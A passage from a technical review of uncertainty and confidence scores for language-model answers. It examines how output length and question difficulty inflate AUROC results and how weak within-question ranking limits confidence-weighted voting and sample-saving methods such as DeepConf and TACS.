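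The results for the other scores varied by model, even among outputs of similar length. For Mistral 7B, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability (CCP) had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five length groups. For the two Llama 2 models, their AUROCs were near or below chance. AttentionScore, which is computed from the model's attention weights, had an AUROC that rose from 0.50 to 0.77 across the length groups for Llama 2 13B but showed no such trend for Mistral. Averaging across the groups would have hidden the rise for Llama 2 13B.

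In RAGTruth, length can also predict errors without any change in the model's reliability. A response counts as wrong if it contains even one unsupported passage, so a longer response has more chances to be wrong. Suppose each 50-token stretch has an independent 15% chance of containing an unsupported statement. A 50-token response would then be wrong 15% of the time and a 300-token response 62% of the time, even though their sentences are equally reliable. A reader who wants a response with no errors therefore has reason to trust the longer one less, but a reader checking a single sentence does not.

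### Responses written to equal length

Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, balanced length when they built the test instead of grouping the outputs afterwards. The task was to follow an instruction, such as including certain keywords in a short résumé. In IFEval, an existing benchmark, wrong responses were longer overall, but correct ones were often longer for instructions about keywords or language.

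GPT-4 wrote correct, clearly wrong and subtly wrong responses of similar length. The comparison set contains responses that five models generated without any control on length. Four models (two Llama 2 models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini) scored the same texts. The table gives the range of AUROCs across these four.

| Score | Natural lengths | Similar lengths, clear errors | Similar lengths, subtle errors |
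|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.61–0.63 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.42–0.52 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.46–0.51 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.46–0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.48–0.53 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 |

Sequence probability predicted errors better than perplexity for all four models when responses kept their natural lengths. When lengths were balanced and errors were clear, perplexity did better for all four, and sequence probability fell below chance. Heo and colleagues conclude that sequence probability had benefited from wrong responses being longer.

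Length is probably not the whole explanation. Stated confidence also changed a great deal between the two versions, and because the model writes it as a number when prompted, it does not automatically rise or fall with each token. The versions also differ in who wrote the text and how obvious the errors are, and either could affect the scores. The subtle errors were hard for every method to detect, including a probe of the models' internal activity, which had an AUROC of at most 0.58.

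### Where the four tests agree

In all three tests that grouped outputs by length, length alone was a weak predictor of errors within a group. This mostly shows that the groups were narrow enough, because grouping by length removes most of the variation in length.

The studies largely agree that when wrong outputs are longer, a score summed over tokens predicts errors better across all outputs than among outputs of similar length. This happened to TokUR in the test by Braun and colleagues, and to sequence probability in the debates and in the instruction-following test. Averaged scores lose less when outputs of similar length are compared, and sometimes gain, as they did for Magistral, in the debates and in the instruction-following test. Sequence probability on RAGTruth is a partial exception, since it worked at every length for one model and at hardly any length for the other two.

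Length does not fully explain why the scores predict errors. In each study, at least one score stayed clearly above chance for some model when the outputs compared were of similar length. But most values for such outputs are between 0.58 and 0.70. At 0.66, a score puts a correct and an incorrect output in the wrong order about a third of the time.

### The case for length as a real signal

Controlling for length can discard useful information if length itself signals uncertainty, as Devic and colleagues argue it does in reasoning models. They tested six reasoning models, all trained from versions of Qwen2.5, on ten question sets with three prompts that ask for stated confidence. Averaged over prompts and question sets, the AUROCs of trace length and stated confidence were within 0.02 to 0.03 of each other for every model. The AUROC of trace length was about the same when the prompt did not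 ask for confidence.

Trace length and stated confidence were only loosely correlated. The researchers rescaled each to mean 0 and variance 1 and added them, so that a long trace and a low stated confidence both raised the uncertainty score. For the 32-billion-parameter models, this sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Such a consistent improvement suggests that length adds information that stated confidence doesn't capture.

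To explain why length works, they looked at "forking" tokens, which are tokens that tend to appear where the next-token distribution has high entropy and the text could have gone several ways. Examples are "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". For each question set, they counted how often the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy appeared in each trace. In two reasoning models, the median correlation between this count and trace length was above 0.8. For one of them, OpenThinker2-32B, the average AUROCs over the ten question sets were:

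| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.728 |
| Count of 50 forking tokens | 0.738 |
| Length and count combined | 0.739 |
| Count of the best single token | 0.724 |
| Sequence probability | 0.744 |

The best single token was "maybe" on seven of the ten question sets. The researchers chose each set's token after seeing which worked best, so 0.724 is somewhat inflated. Adding length to the count barely helped, which suggests that the two carry nearly the same information. This result does not show whether forking tokens make length informative or whether longer traces simply contain more of them.

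Another possible explanation is the training method. Many reasoning models learn through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to a question and rewards the better ones. Its standard objective divides each answer's reward or penalty by the answer's length. A penalty of 1 is 0.01 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens but 0.001 per token for one of 1,000 tokens. Training can therefore make wrong answers longer, and length would then predict errors only because of this division.

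Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide the loss by output length. The average AUROC of length over ten question sets rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the effect does not require the length-biased objective. Both gains were small, and nearly half of the gain with Dr. GRPO came from TriviaQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.538 to 0.683. On two question sets, length became a worse predictor.

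### Length without reasoning training

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training changes the relationship between length and correctness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that length can predict correctness equally well without such training. The study compares eight open-weight model configurations on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. The configurations are two Qwen3 models (each run with its reasoning mode on and off), two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models. A program graded the answers by exact match, so short outputs could not score higher just for being short.

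On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with free-form answers, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for the four reasoning configurations and 0.878 for the other four. Gemma 3 27B, which the paper says had no reasoning training, had the highest value, 0.929. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be more strongly associated with correctness with reasoning on, and reports that the prediction failed.

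The comparison is less clean than the two averages suggest, because Qwen3 with reasoning switched off has the same weights, and so the same reasoning training, as Qwen3 with reasoning on. Its results can show that length can be informative when a model doesn't use its reasoning mode, but not when a model has had no reasoning training. Only the two Gemma models test that. Their results refute the idea that length never works without reasoning training, but they don't show that the training makes no difference. Devic and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training on the same questions, and found that length usually became a better score.

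Althoubi attributes the different results to answer format. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics with free-form answers, but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Worked solutions vary more in length, and this variation corresponds to how hard the problem is. Devic and colleagues mainly used knowledge questions, many of them multiple choice.

Lucky guesses also limit how well any score can predict errors on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the four-option science questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, about 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. No score could distinguish these from unlucky guesses, so even the best score would rank a lucky guess above a wrong answer only half the time. The highest possible AUROC would be about 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5, or 0.735. Part of the gap between formats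 may therefore come from guessing rather than length.

Format is a plausible explanation, but all the study's free-form questions are mathematics problems, so the explanation could also be subject matter. One result from Devic and colleagues also fits poorly with a simple split by format. For OpenThinker2-32B, length reached 0.795 on a multiple-choice medical test but only 0.746 on one of the free-form question sets.

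### How well length transfers

Althoubi calls length the least portable signal in the study. On average, length predicted errors less well outside MATH-500 in all eight configurations, with drops of 0.079 to 0.220. Its drop was the largest of any signal in six configurations and within 0.003 of the largest in the other two. Sequence log probability improved in six of the eight.

A token count has no parameters to fit, so "poor transfer" here means only that the same count ranked answers less well on other benchmarks. Two of the four were multiple-choice tests, where the format and lucky guesses lower the AUROC. On AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, length reached an AUROC of 0.965 for one configuration, higher than any result on MATH-500. The drops on other benchmarks are a reason not to assume that length will work on a new kind of task, but they do not show that it fails on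 every new benchmark.

Length also did not help choose among several answers. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, including one that used length, with eight configurations on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time.

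The study's main finding is that two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. This held in all ten comparisons within the Qwen3 models. On MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Repeated errors raise agreement-based scores, and length matching cannot fix this. For the same model, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.952 with reasoning off to 0.918 with it on.

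### What matching can remove

A score that stops predicting errors after matching on length is hard to interpret, as the count of words such as "maybe" and "wait" illustrates. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, this count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi subtracted the part that a regression on length predicted. Braun and colleagues counted different words of doubt in each trace and found a similar but weaker pattern. When they compared only outputs of similar length, the AUROC fell from 0.559 to 0.521 for Gemma 4, from 0.604 to 0.544 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.634 to 0.586 for Magistral.

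Althoubi concludes that counts of hedging words are measures of length. There is strong evidence that they mostly duplicate length, but some signal may remain. When Althoubi adjusted for length by dividing the count by it instead of using regression, the AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.611, still above chance. The duplication also doesn't show that the words are irrelevant. If uncertainty leads a model to try several approaches, it will write more hedging words and more tokens. Length then partly reflects uncertainty, so holding it fixed removes part of the signal being tested.

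Suppose a model answers 100 questions directly in 500 tokens each and gets 90 right. On another 100, it checks its work three times, writes 800 tokens and gets 50 right. The number of checks predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.74 over all 200 answers, but 0.5 within each length group, where it is constant. The results would be the same if the second group covered topics on which the model had merely learned to write long, repetitive solutions, so matching answers by length cannot distinguish these cases. An experiment would have to change how often the model checks its work on the same question and measure the effect on length, scores and accuracy.

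Whether to control for length therefore depends on the purpose of the test. An operator who wants to filter one model's answers on a familiar task can use whatever predicts errors, including length, so the AUROC over all outputs is the relevant result. A developer deciding whether to use a more elaborate score needs to know what it adds to a token count, which takes no extra computation. TokUR needs five extra runs through the text and beat length by only 0.01 before matching. For the developer, the regression in the UMAS study is a more direct test than matching, because it keeps length as a predictor and measures what the score adds.

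A score that relies on length is also riskier to use when conditions change. Instructions to be brief, a new token limit or a different kind of task can change the length of outputs without changing their reliability. In IFEval, whether longer responses were more or less likely to be correct depended on the type of instruction, so a filter that rejects long responses would work for some types but reject mainly correct responses for others.

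## Can scores tell right from wrong answers to the same question?

Confidence scores usually tell right from wrong answers to the same question only a little better than chance, and for some models no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from five reasoning models. The logit gap gave the right answer higher confidence about 58% of the time when both answers were to the same question, compared with about 80% when they were to different questions.

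A question's topic, wording and difficulty are the same for all of its answers, so they can't help a score rank those answers. A score that ranks right answers above wrong ones must therefore carry information about the individual answers.

### A pooled AUROC of 0.9 and a within-question AUROC of 0.5

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with two questions that a model answers ten times each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten have a confidence score of 1. One answer to the second question is right, and all ten have a score of 0. Together there are ten right and ten wrong answers, which form 100 pairs:

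| Right answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | Second question | 81 | Right order |
| First question | First question | 9 | Tie |
| Second question | Second question | 9 | Tie |
| Second question | First question | 1 | Wrong order |

The AUROC over all answers, or pooled AUROC, is 0.9 if ties count as half. Within each question, every pair of answers is tied, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5. The score identifies the easier question but can't help anyone choose between answers to the same question.

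The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the results for the two kinds of pair:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\, A_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\, A_{\text{different}}$$

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18, *A*<sub>same</sub> is 0.5 and *A*<sub>different</sub> is 81/82, or 0.988.

Zhou and colleagues found that the logit gap had an average AUROC of 0.583 for same-question pairs and 0.801 for different-question pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the different-question figure, because 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. A share this large is normal. If a model were equally accurate on every question, same-question pairs would make up one in 30 pairs on a 30-question test and one in 198 on a 198-question test.

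*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) derives the same formula and notes that any score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. This includes semantic entropy, which gives all answers to a question the same score. The paper also notes that λ is zero when a test includes only one answer per question, so even a very high AUROC cannot show that the score distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question.

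A score can have a nearly perfect pooled AUROC even if it ranks every wrong answer above every right answer to the same question. Bulut used 256 attempts by a small reasoning model at each of 128 mathematics problems, and scored each attempt by the share of the other 255 attempts at that problem that were right. The pooled AUROC was 0.981. If 128 attempts at a problem are right, for example, each right attempt scores 127/255 and each wrong one scores 128/255, because an attempt does not count itself. Every wrong attempt therefore ranks above every right one, and the within-question AUROC is 0.

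### Five models and four scores

Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, two Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS-20B on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question 512 times. The researchers gave each response four scores by averaging the logit gap, top-20 self-certainty, top-20 entropy and maximum log probability over the whole response.

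The table gives the within-question AUROC for two of the scores, with each question counting equally. The "between questions" columns give the chance that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often also has higher average confidence.

| Model | Logit gap, within | Logit gap, between | Entropy, within | Entropy, between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.647 |
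| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.502 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.666 | 0.774 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.482 | 0.623 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.510 | 0.632 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.532 | 0.664 |

Self-certainty gave almost the same results as the logit gap, and maximum log probability almost the same as entropy. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. For the Qwen models, whether the ranking was useful depended on the score. These results support Kang and colleagues' preference for self-certainty over entropy when choosing among answers, though not for every model.

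The between-question result was higher in all 60 combinations of model, question set and score, but part of the difference comes from averaging. A question's confidence is averaged over hundreds of answers, which cancels most of the random variation, while a single answer's score keeps all of it. The comparison of pairs avoids this problem because it uses single answers on both sides.

Very easy and very hard questions also widen the gap between the two tests' results. They are the easiest to tell apart, but many have only right or only wrong answers, so the within-question test excludes those. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 865 of 1,290 model–question combinations with both kinds of answer. The between-question result for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, compared with 0.615 within questions, and the 95% interval for the remaining difference included zero.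 For Gemma 4 26B, the within-question result was higher than the between-question result (0.568 versus 0.498). For entropy and maximum log probability, the average between-question advantage shrank but stayed clearly above zero.

These results narrow the conclusion we can draw from the 0.80 and 0.58. Scores are good at separating questions a model nearly always gets right from those it nearly always gets wrong. Among questions of intermediate difficulty, the logit gap and self-certainty are only modestly good at ranking either questions or answers, and not clearly better at ranking questions.

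Answers to the same question can still differ in length. If a model's wrong answers to a question are longer than its right ones, a score that varies with length can separate them.

### What the beginning and end of a response predict

The information about the question appears early in a response, and the information about the answer appears late. Zhou and colleagues showed this by averaging the logit gap over different parts of the same responses:

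| Part of the response | Between questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Whole response | 0.740 | 0.615 |

Confidence scores computed from the first 1,000 tokens rank questions nearly as well as scores from the whole response, but they don't predict which attempts at a question will succeed. Scores from the last 1,000 tokens rank answers to the same question slightly better than scores from the whole response. Averaging over more tokens in some responses than in others can't alone explain this result, because the window is the same size for nearly every response.

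The final answer does not explain the result, since the within-question AUROC was still 0.628 after its tokens were removed from the last 1,000. In the text that models write after their reasoning, the AUROC rose from 0.537 in the first quarter to 0.621 in the last. The content also changes between quarters, so position may not be the cause of the rise. Gemma 4 26B was an exception to the overall pattern, with a lower AUROC for the last 1,000 tokens (0.533) than for the whole response (0.568).

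Bulut found the same weakness in a different kind of early signal, a probe that reads the model's internal activity. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 reported in the earlier paper whose probe Bulut reconstructed. But on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, the within-question AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested up to 512 tokens.

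A probe trained on all problems together might overlook information about individual attempts, so Bulut trained another after subtracting each problem's average activity. It reached only 0.556 after 32 tokens. Probes trained separately on each problem showed a strong early signal for only three of the 22 problems. Failures were rare in these three, and in two of them the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. In those short attempts, the model had apparently answered without reasoning, which is easy to detect but is not how most attempts at hard problems fail.

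### The best-calibrated score helped voting least

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, argue that calibration is a poor indicator of whether a score can improve a vote. A score based only on each question's difficulty can be perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for choosing among answers to the same question.

They measure within-question discrimination, the share of pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question in which the right answer has the higher confidence. This is *A*<sub>same</sub> in the formula above, except for how ties are treated. They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 30 responses to each question, on school mathematics, harder mathematics, general knowledge and various reasoning tasks.

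They then used each score to weight a vote among the responses. The last column of the table shows how much smaller a sample the weighted vote needed to match a plain majority vote.

| Score | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Saving with ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
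| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The score with the lowest calibration error helped least. Ranking the four scores by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by savings. With only four scores, two unrelated rankings would match one time in 24, so this evidence is suggestive, not strong.

P(True) beat chance for every model on every set of questions, but its discrimination ranged from 53.5% to 81.4%. These models are older than those Zhou and colleagues tested, and their responses are much shorter, so the 62.3% may not hold for long reasoning traces.

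Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked two people to look for poor reasoning in 90 responses without seeing the confidence scores or the correct answers. They found signs of it in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and in 33% of those with relatively high confidence. Typical signs were a missing calculation or a result that was not among the options. This suggests that the model's confidence partly reflects the quality of a response.

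### Does confidence depend on the logic of a response?

In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion about scores based on token probabilities. They had three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters write ten responses to each question and chose the response with the highest confidence. They then chose again from the same responses, using scores that should contain less information about the reasoning. In one test they shuffled the sentences in each response before computing the score, and in another they computed it with a much weaker model of 0.5 billion parameters.

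The table gives the accuracy of the chosen responses, averaged over the three models and five sets of mathematics, science and logic questions. The averages come from the paper's detailed results, because some of its summary tables contain conflicting values.

| Score | Original | Shuffled sentences | Weaker scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 58.6% | 57.3% | 56.2% |
| Mean log-likelihood | 57.3% | 56.4% | 55.9% |
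| Entropy | 57.0% | 55.5% | 55.9% |

Accuracy fell by only 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly measure how fluent each sentence is, not whether each step follows from the last.

These losses are hard to judge without knowing how much the scores helped originally. If choosing by confidence beats a random choice by only three points, losing one or two points removes much of the benefit. Comparing the within-question AUROC before and after shuffling would be a more direct test.

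Kim and Kim also found that keeping only the opening of each response barely changed the accuracy, which seems to contradict the finding that the first 1,000 tokens are uninformative. But they tested this only with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where choosing by any of the three scores gave at least 95.6% accuracy. Even a random choice will usually be right when nearly all responses are right.

The paper proposes a score that subtracts a version computed without links between sentences, to isolate the contribution of the reasoning. It reports that selecting responses with this score gives better results than using self-certainty, but ordinary self-certainty did better on all five question sets in its results.

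Their finding is compatible with the human ratings that Taubenfeld and colleagues collected. Those ratings concerned the confidence the model gives after rereading its whole response. That confidence may reflect a missing step even if an average over token probabilities does not.

### Choosing one answer or weighting a vote

Choosing the most confident answer is usually less accurate than taking a majority vote over the same answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, Kang and colleagues found an average accuracy of 52.7% when choosing by self-certainty and 56.2% with a majority vote. Taking the first usable answer gave 47.9%, so self-certainty did help identify correct answers. Their rank-weighted vote, in which more confident answers count for more, reached 56.5%.

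That gain of about a third of a percentage point held for three of the four weightings tested. The steepest weighting, which came closest to choosing the single most confident answer, did worse than a majority vote. Choosing by confidence may be useful for tasks such as writing programs, where every response is different and a vote is impossible. On one set of programming tasks, selecting by self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models tested.

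Fu and colleagues reported much larger gains for DeepConf, which discards the least confident traces before a weighted vote. They tested 14 combinations of model and question set, with 512 traces per question. Weighting the votes by average confidence without discarding any traces raised mean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence raised it by 2.3 points, from 83.7% to 86.0%.

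Nearly 90% of that improvement came from one of the three models, DeepSeek-8B. Its accuracy on the HMMT mathematics competition rose from 69.6% to 83.9%, or about four more of the 30 problems. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the same competition fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on the same 256 responses per question, averaged over their five models and three question sets:

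| Method | Accuracy | Change from majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78.71% | – |
| Most confident answer by self-certainty | 73.85% | −4.86 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 79.63% | +0.92 |
| DeepConf, least confident windows, keep 10% | 77.51% | −1.20 |
| DeepConf, least confident windows, keep 90% | 78.98% | +0.27 |
| DeepConf, tail confidence, keep 10% | 79.29% | +0.58 |
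| DeepConf, tail confidence, keep 90% | 79.11% | +0.40 |
| Vote weighted by logit gap rank, last 500 tokens | 79.71% | +1.01 |

Discarding most of the traces is riskier when there are fewer to start with. Keeping a tenth leaves about 51 votes from 512 traces but only about 13 from 128. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that, with 128 traces, DeepConf-style scores barely changed the majority vote except when this filter sharply reduced the number of votes.

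### Why a weak ranking can improve a vote

A vote combines many answers, so small differences in confidence can add up while random variation cancels out. Choosing the most confident answer relies on a single score, so one wrong answer with an unusually high score is enough to cause an error. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are right and the score is unrelated to correctness. The most confident answer is then right 60% of the time, but a majority vote over a large sample is almost always right.

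The effect of a weak score can be worked out for a question with one right and one wrong answer. Let *p* be the share of responses that are right and *A* the within-question AUROC, and let each vote count in proportion to its confidence rank. In a large sample, the right answer wins if

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + (2A - 1)\,p\,(1-p) > 0$$

With *A* = 0.5, the rank-weighted vote is equivalent to an ordinary majority vote, so the right answer needs more than 50% of the responses to win. With *A* = 0.6, the right answer needs only about 45%. If 46 of 100 responses are right, for example, the majority vote fails, but the rank-weighted vote succeeds by about 2,571 points to 2,479. So a score that ranks 60% of pairs correctly can change the result, but only when the vote is close.

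Even with a perfect ranking (*A* = 1), the right answer needs about 29% of the responses to win the vote. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five responses, where four share a wrong answer and have a confidence of 1 each, and the only right one has a confidence of 2. The ranking is perfect, but the wrong answer wins 4 to 2 when the confidences are added up. Swapping the scores among the five responses would not change the winner, so voting accuracy doesn't measure how well a score ranks answers.

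The weights must also be on a suitable scale. Taubenfeld and colleagues weight each vote in proportion to *e*<sup>*c*/*T*</sup>, where *c* is the stated confidence and *T* is a constant they tune on a tenth of the data. With *T* = 1 and confidence stated from 0 to 100, a vote with ten more points of confidence counts about 22,000 times as much. The weighted vote then amounts to choosing the most confident answer, and it did worse than a majority vote.

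Averaging confidence separately for each answer causes a different problem, because an answer that appears once with high confidence can outscore one that appears 40 times with slightly lower confidence. When Kang and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 46.9% with eight responses to 32.9% with 64, while majority-vote accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.4%.

Weighting votes by a confidence score helps most when the score tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, the score over the last 1,000 tokens had a within-question AUROC of 0.65 to 0.68 for three models, and weighting the 256 votes by it raised their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.5 points. The other two models had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.58 and gained nothing. They also had the highest accuracy under a majority vote, 91% and 85%, so they had fewer errors to correct.

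### Using early confidence to save samples

Zhou and colleagues built a sampling method, Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS), on the difference between early and late confidence. It has two steps:

1. Keep sampling responses until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until there are 256 in total. Each model has its own threshold, set on a separate mathematics competition.
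2. Rank all the responses by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens, and weight their votes by rank.

The first step samples more responses for questions that look hard. In simulations with stored responses, the method used 43.5 responses per question on average. It reached 79.54% accuracy with 82.4% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 256 responses, which reached 78.71%.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to 256 responses |
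|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 256 responses | 78.71% | 1.000 |
| Majority vote, 32 responses | 78.27% | 0.125 |
| DeepConf with early stopping, keep 10% | 76.89% | 0.176 |
| DeepConf with early stopping, keep 90% | 79.00% | 0.555 |
| First step of TACS, majority vote | 78.44% | 0.176 |
| Both steps of TACS | 79.54% | 0.176 |

Most of the reduction in tokens comes from comparing TACS with a baseline of 256 responses, far more than these questions need. A plain majority vote over 32 responses used fewer tokens than TACS and was only 0.44 points less accurate than one over 256. Compared with the 32-response vote, the first step of TACS gained 0.17 points but used about 40% more tokens. The weighted vote then added 1.10 points without using more tokens. A weighted vote over a fixed 32 responses would show whether the first step is worth the extra tokens, but the published baselines do not include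 one.

DeepConf's savings look less impressive against the same baseline. In this comparison, the DeepConf version that keeps 10% of traces used more tokens than a majority vote over 32 responses and was less accurate.

### Which uses need within-question ranking?

A score that gives every answer to a question the same value can still work well for withholding answers, routing questions and deciding how many samples to draw for each question.

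Choosing an answer, weighting votes, discarding traces and stopping weak traces early all require a score that distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question. Early stopping is especially difficult because the signal appears late. If other scores behave like the logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens, a rule that stops traces within that span would save tokens but would choose which traces to stop no better than random.

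Training on confidence is the most demanding of these uses. Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as its only reward, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the more confident ones, so it gains nothing from a score's ability to separate easy questions from hard ones. Zhou and colleagues found an average result of 0.584 for self-certainty on same-question pairs. At that rate, about 42% of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer would favour the wrong one. Training repeats such comparisons many times and changes the model that produces the scores, so these errors can accumulate, unlike in a single vote.

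## Do scores still predict errors among questions of similar difficulty?

Some scores still predict errors among questions of similar difficulty, but they often add little once the difficulty of each question is known. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models and found that stated confidence improved the prediction of errors about six times as much when they controlled for length as when they controlled for difficulty.

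Hard questions tend to lower both confidence and accuracy, so a score could predict errors just by reflecting how hard a question is in general. An outside observer without access to the model could do the same by guessing that it will do worse on olympiad problems than on simple sums. The model's own signals are worth collecting if they provide more information than this, for example that this particular model never learned a fact that most other models did.

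Controlling for difficulty is less strict than comparing answers to the same question. Two questions can be equally hard for other solvers even though the model can answer only one of them correctly, so a score can still perform well by distinguishing between those two questions.

### Four measures of difficulty

The traditional measure of difficulty in educational testing is the share of people who get a question wrong. It requires many test-takers, and questions that are hard for people are not always hard for language models.

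Researchers can also measure difficulty with other models instead of people. Bao and colleagues had eight models answer each question. When studying one model, they defined a question's difficulty as the share of the other seven that got it wrong. If five of the seven fail, the difficulty is 5/7, or 0.71. Including the model under study would count its own mistakes towards the difficulty that its score is supposed to match.

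A third option is to have an expert or a language model rate each question's difficulty. These ratings are easy to collect, but they predict solvers' performance rather than measure it.

The Rasch model, from the theory of educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of solvers together. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, apply it to language models. The probability that model *i* answers question *q* correctly is

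$$P_{iq} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_q)}}$$

where *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's ability and *b<sub>q</sub>* the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3.

The Rasch formula puts questions in the same order of difficulty for every model, so it can't represent gaps specific to one model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues asked 20 models how likely their answers to 100 medical questions were to be wrong, and compared the replies with error probabilities from the Rasch model. Their main result was that the two agreed better when the prompt included the question's average error probability across models. The measure of disagreement fell from 4.13 to 1.59 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 1.06 to 1.00 for GPT-5. But for any one model, the Rasch error probability depends only on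 the question's difficulty, which the prompt had supplied. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models got better at recognising their own errors.

Different measures of difficulty agree only partly. Bao and colleagues used 500 problems from each of two mathematics collections, HARP and E2H-AMC, which come with difficulty labels based on human data. The rank correlation between these labels and the error rate of the eight models was 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC. Difficulty measured by error rate also depends on the choice of models. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in every possible way, the correlation between the two groups' error rates ranged from 0.37 to 0.53 on HARP and from 0.68 to 0.87 on E2H-AMC.

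### Which scores track difficulty?

Bao and colleagues measured how strongly each score correlates with the error rate of the other models. They then repeated the analysis using only the questions that the model under study had answered correctly. The table gives average rank correlations.

| Score | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, correct only | E2H-AMC, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
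| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Solution length | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Mean token entropy tracks difficulty much less closely than the other three scores. The averages cover four models for the first two scores and eight for the others, but this does not explain the gap. Wherever the paper reports all four scores for the same model, mean token entropy had the lowest correlation with difficulty, between 0.03 and 0.33. Confidence stated as a number fell between mean token entropy and the other two scores, with correlations of 0.39 on HARP and 0.29 on E2H-AMC. Models' direct ratings of a problem's difficulty, from 1 to 5, had correlations of 0.47 on HARP and 0.39 on E2H-AMC, slightly lower than those for semantic entropy.

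The pattern partly extends beyond mathematics. For three models on reading comprehension, logical deduction and exam questions, disagreement across rewordings had correlations of 0.24 to 0.48. Solution length also rose with difficulty in every test, but token entropy sometimes fell.

Bao and colleagues conclude from the correlations among correct answers that the scores carry information about difficulty beyond their ability to predict the model's own errors. Luck could also explain these correlations, because a model sometimes gets a hard question right by chance, especially on HARP, where the problems are multiple choice. A score that reflected only the model's own chance of being right should give lucky answers high uncertainty, and since lucky answers are more common on hard questions, it would also correlate with difficulty among correct answers. Among wrong answers, the correlations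 were much weaker, between 0.14 and 0.21.

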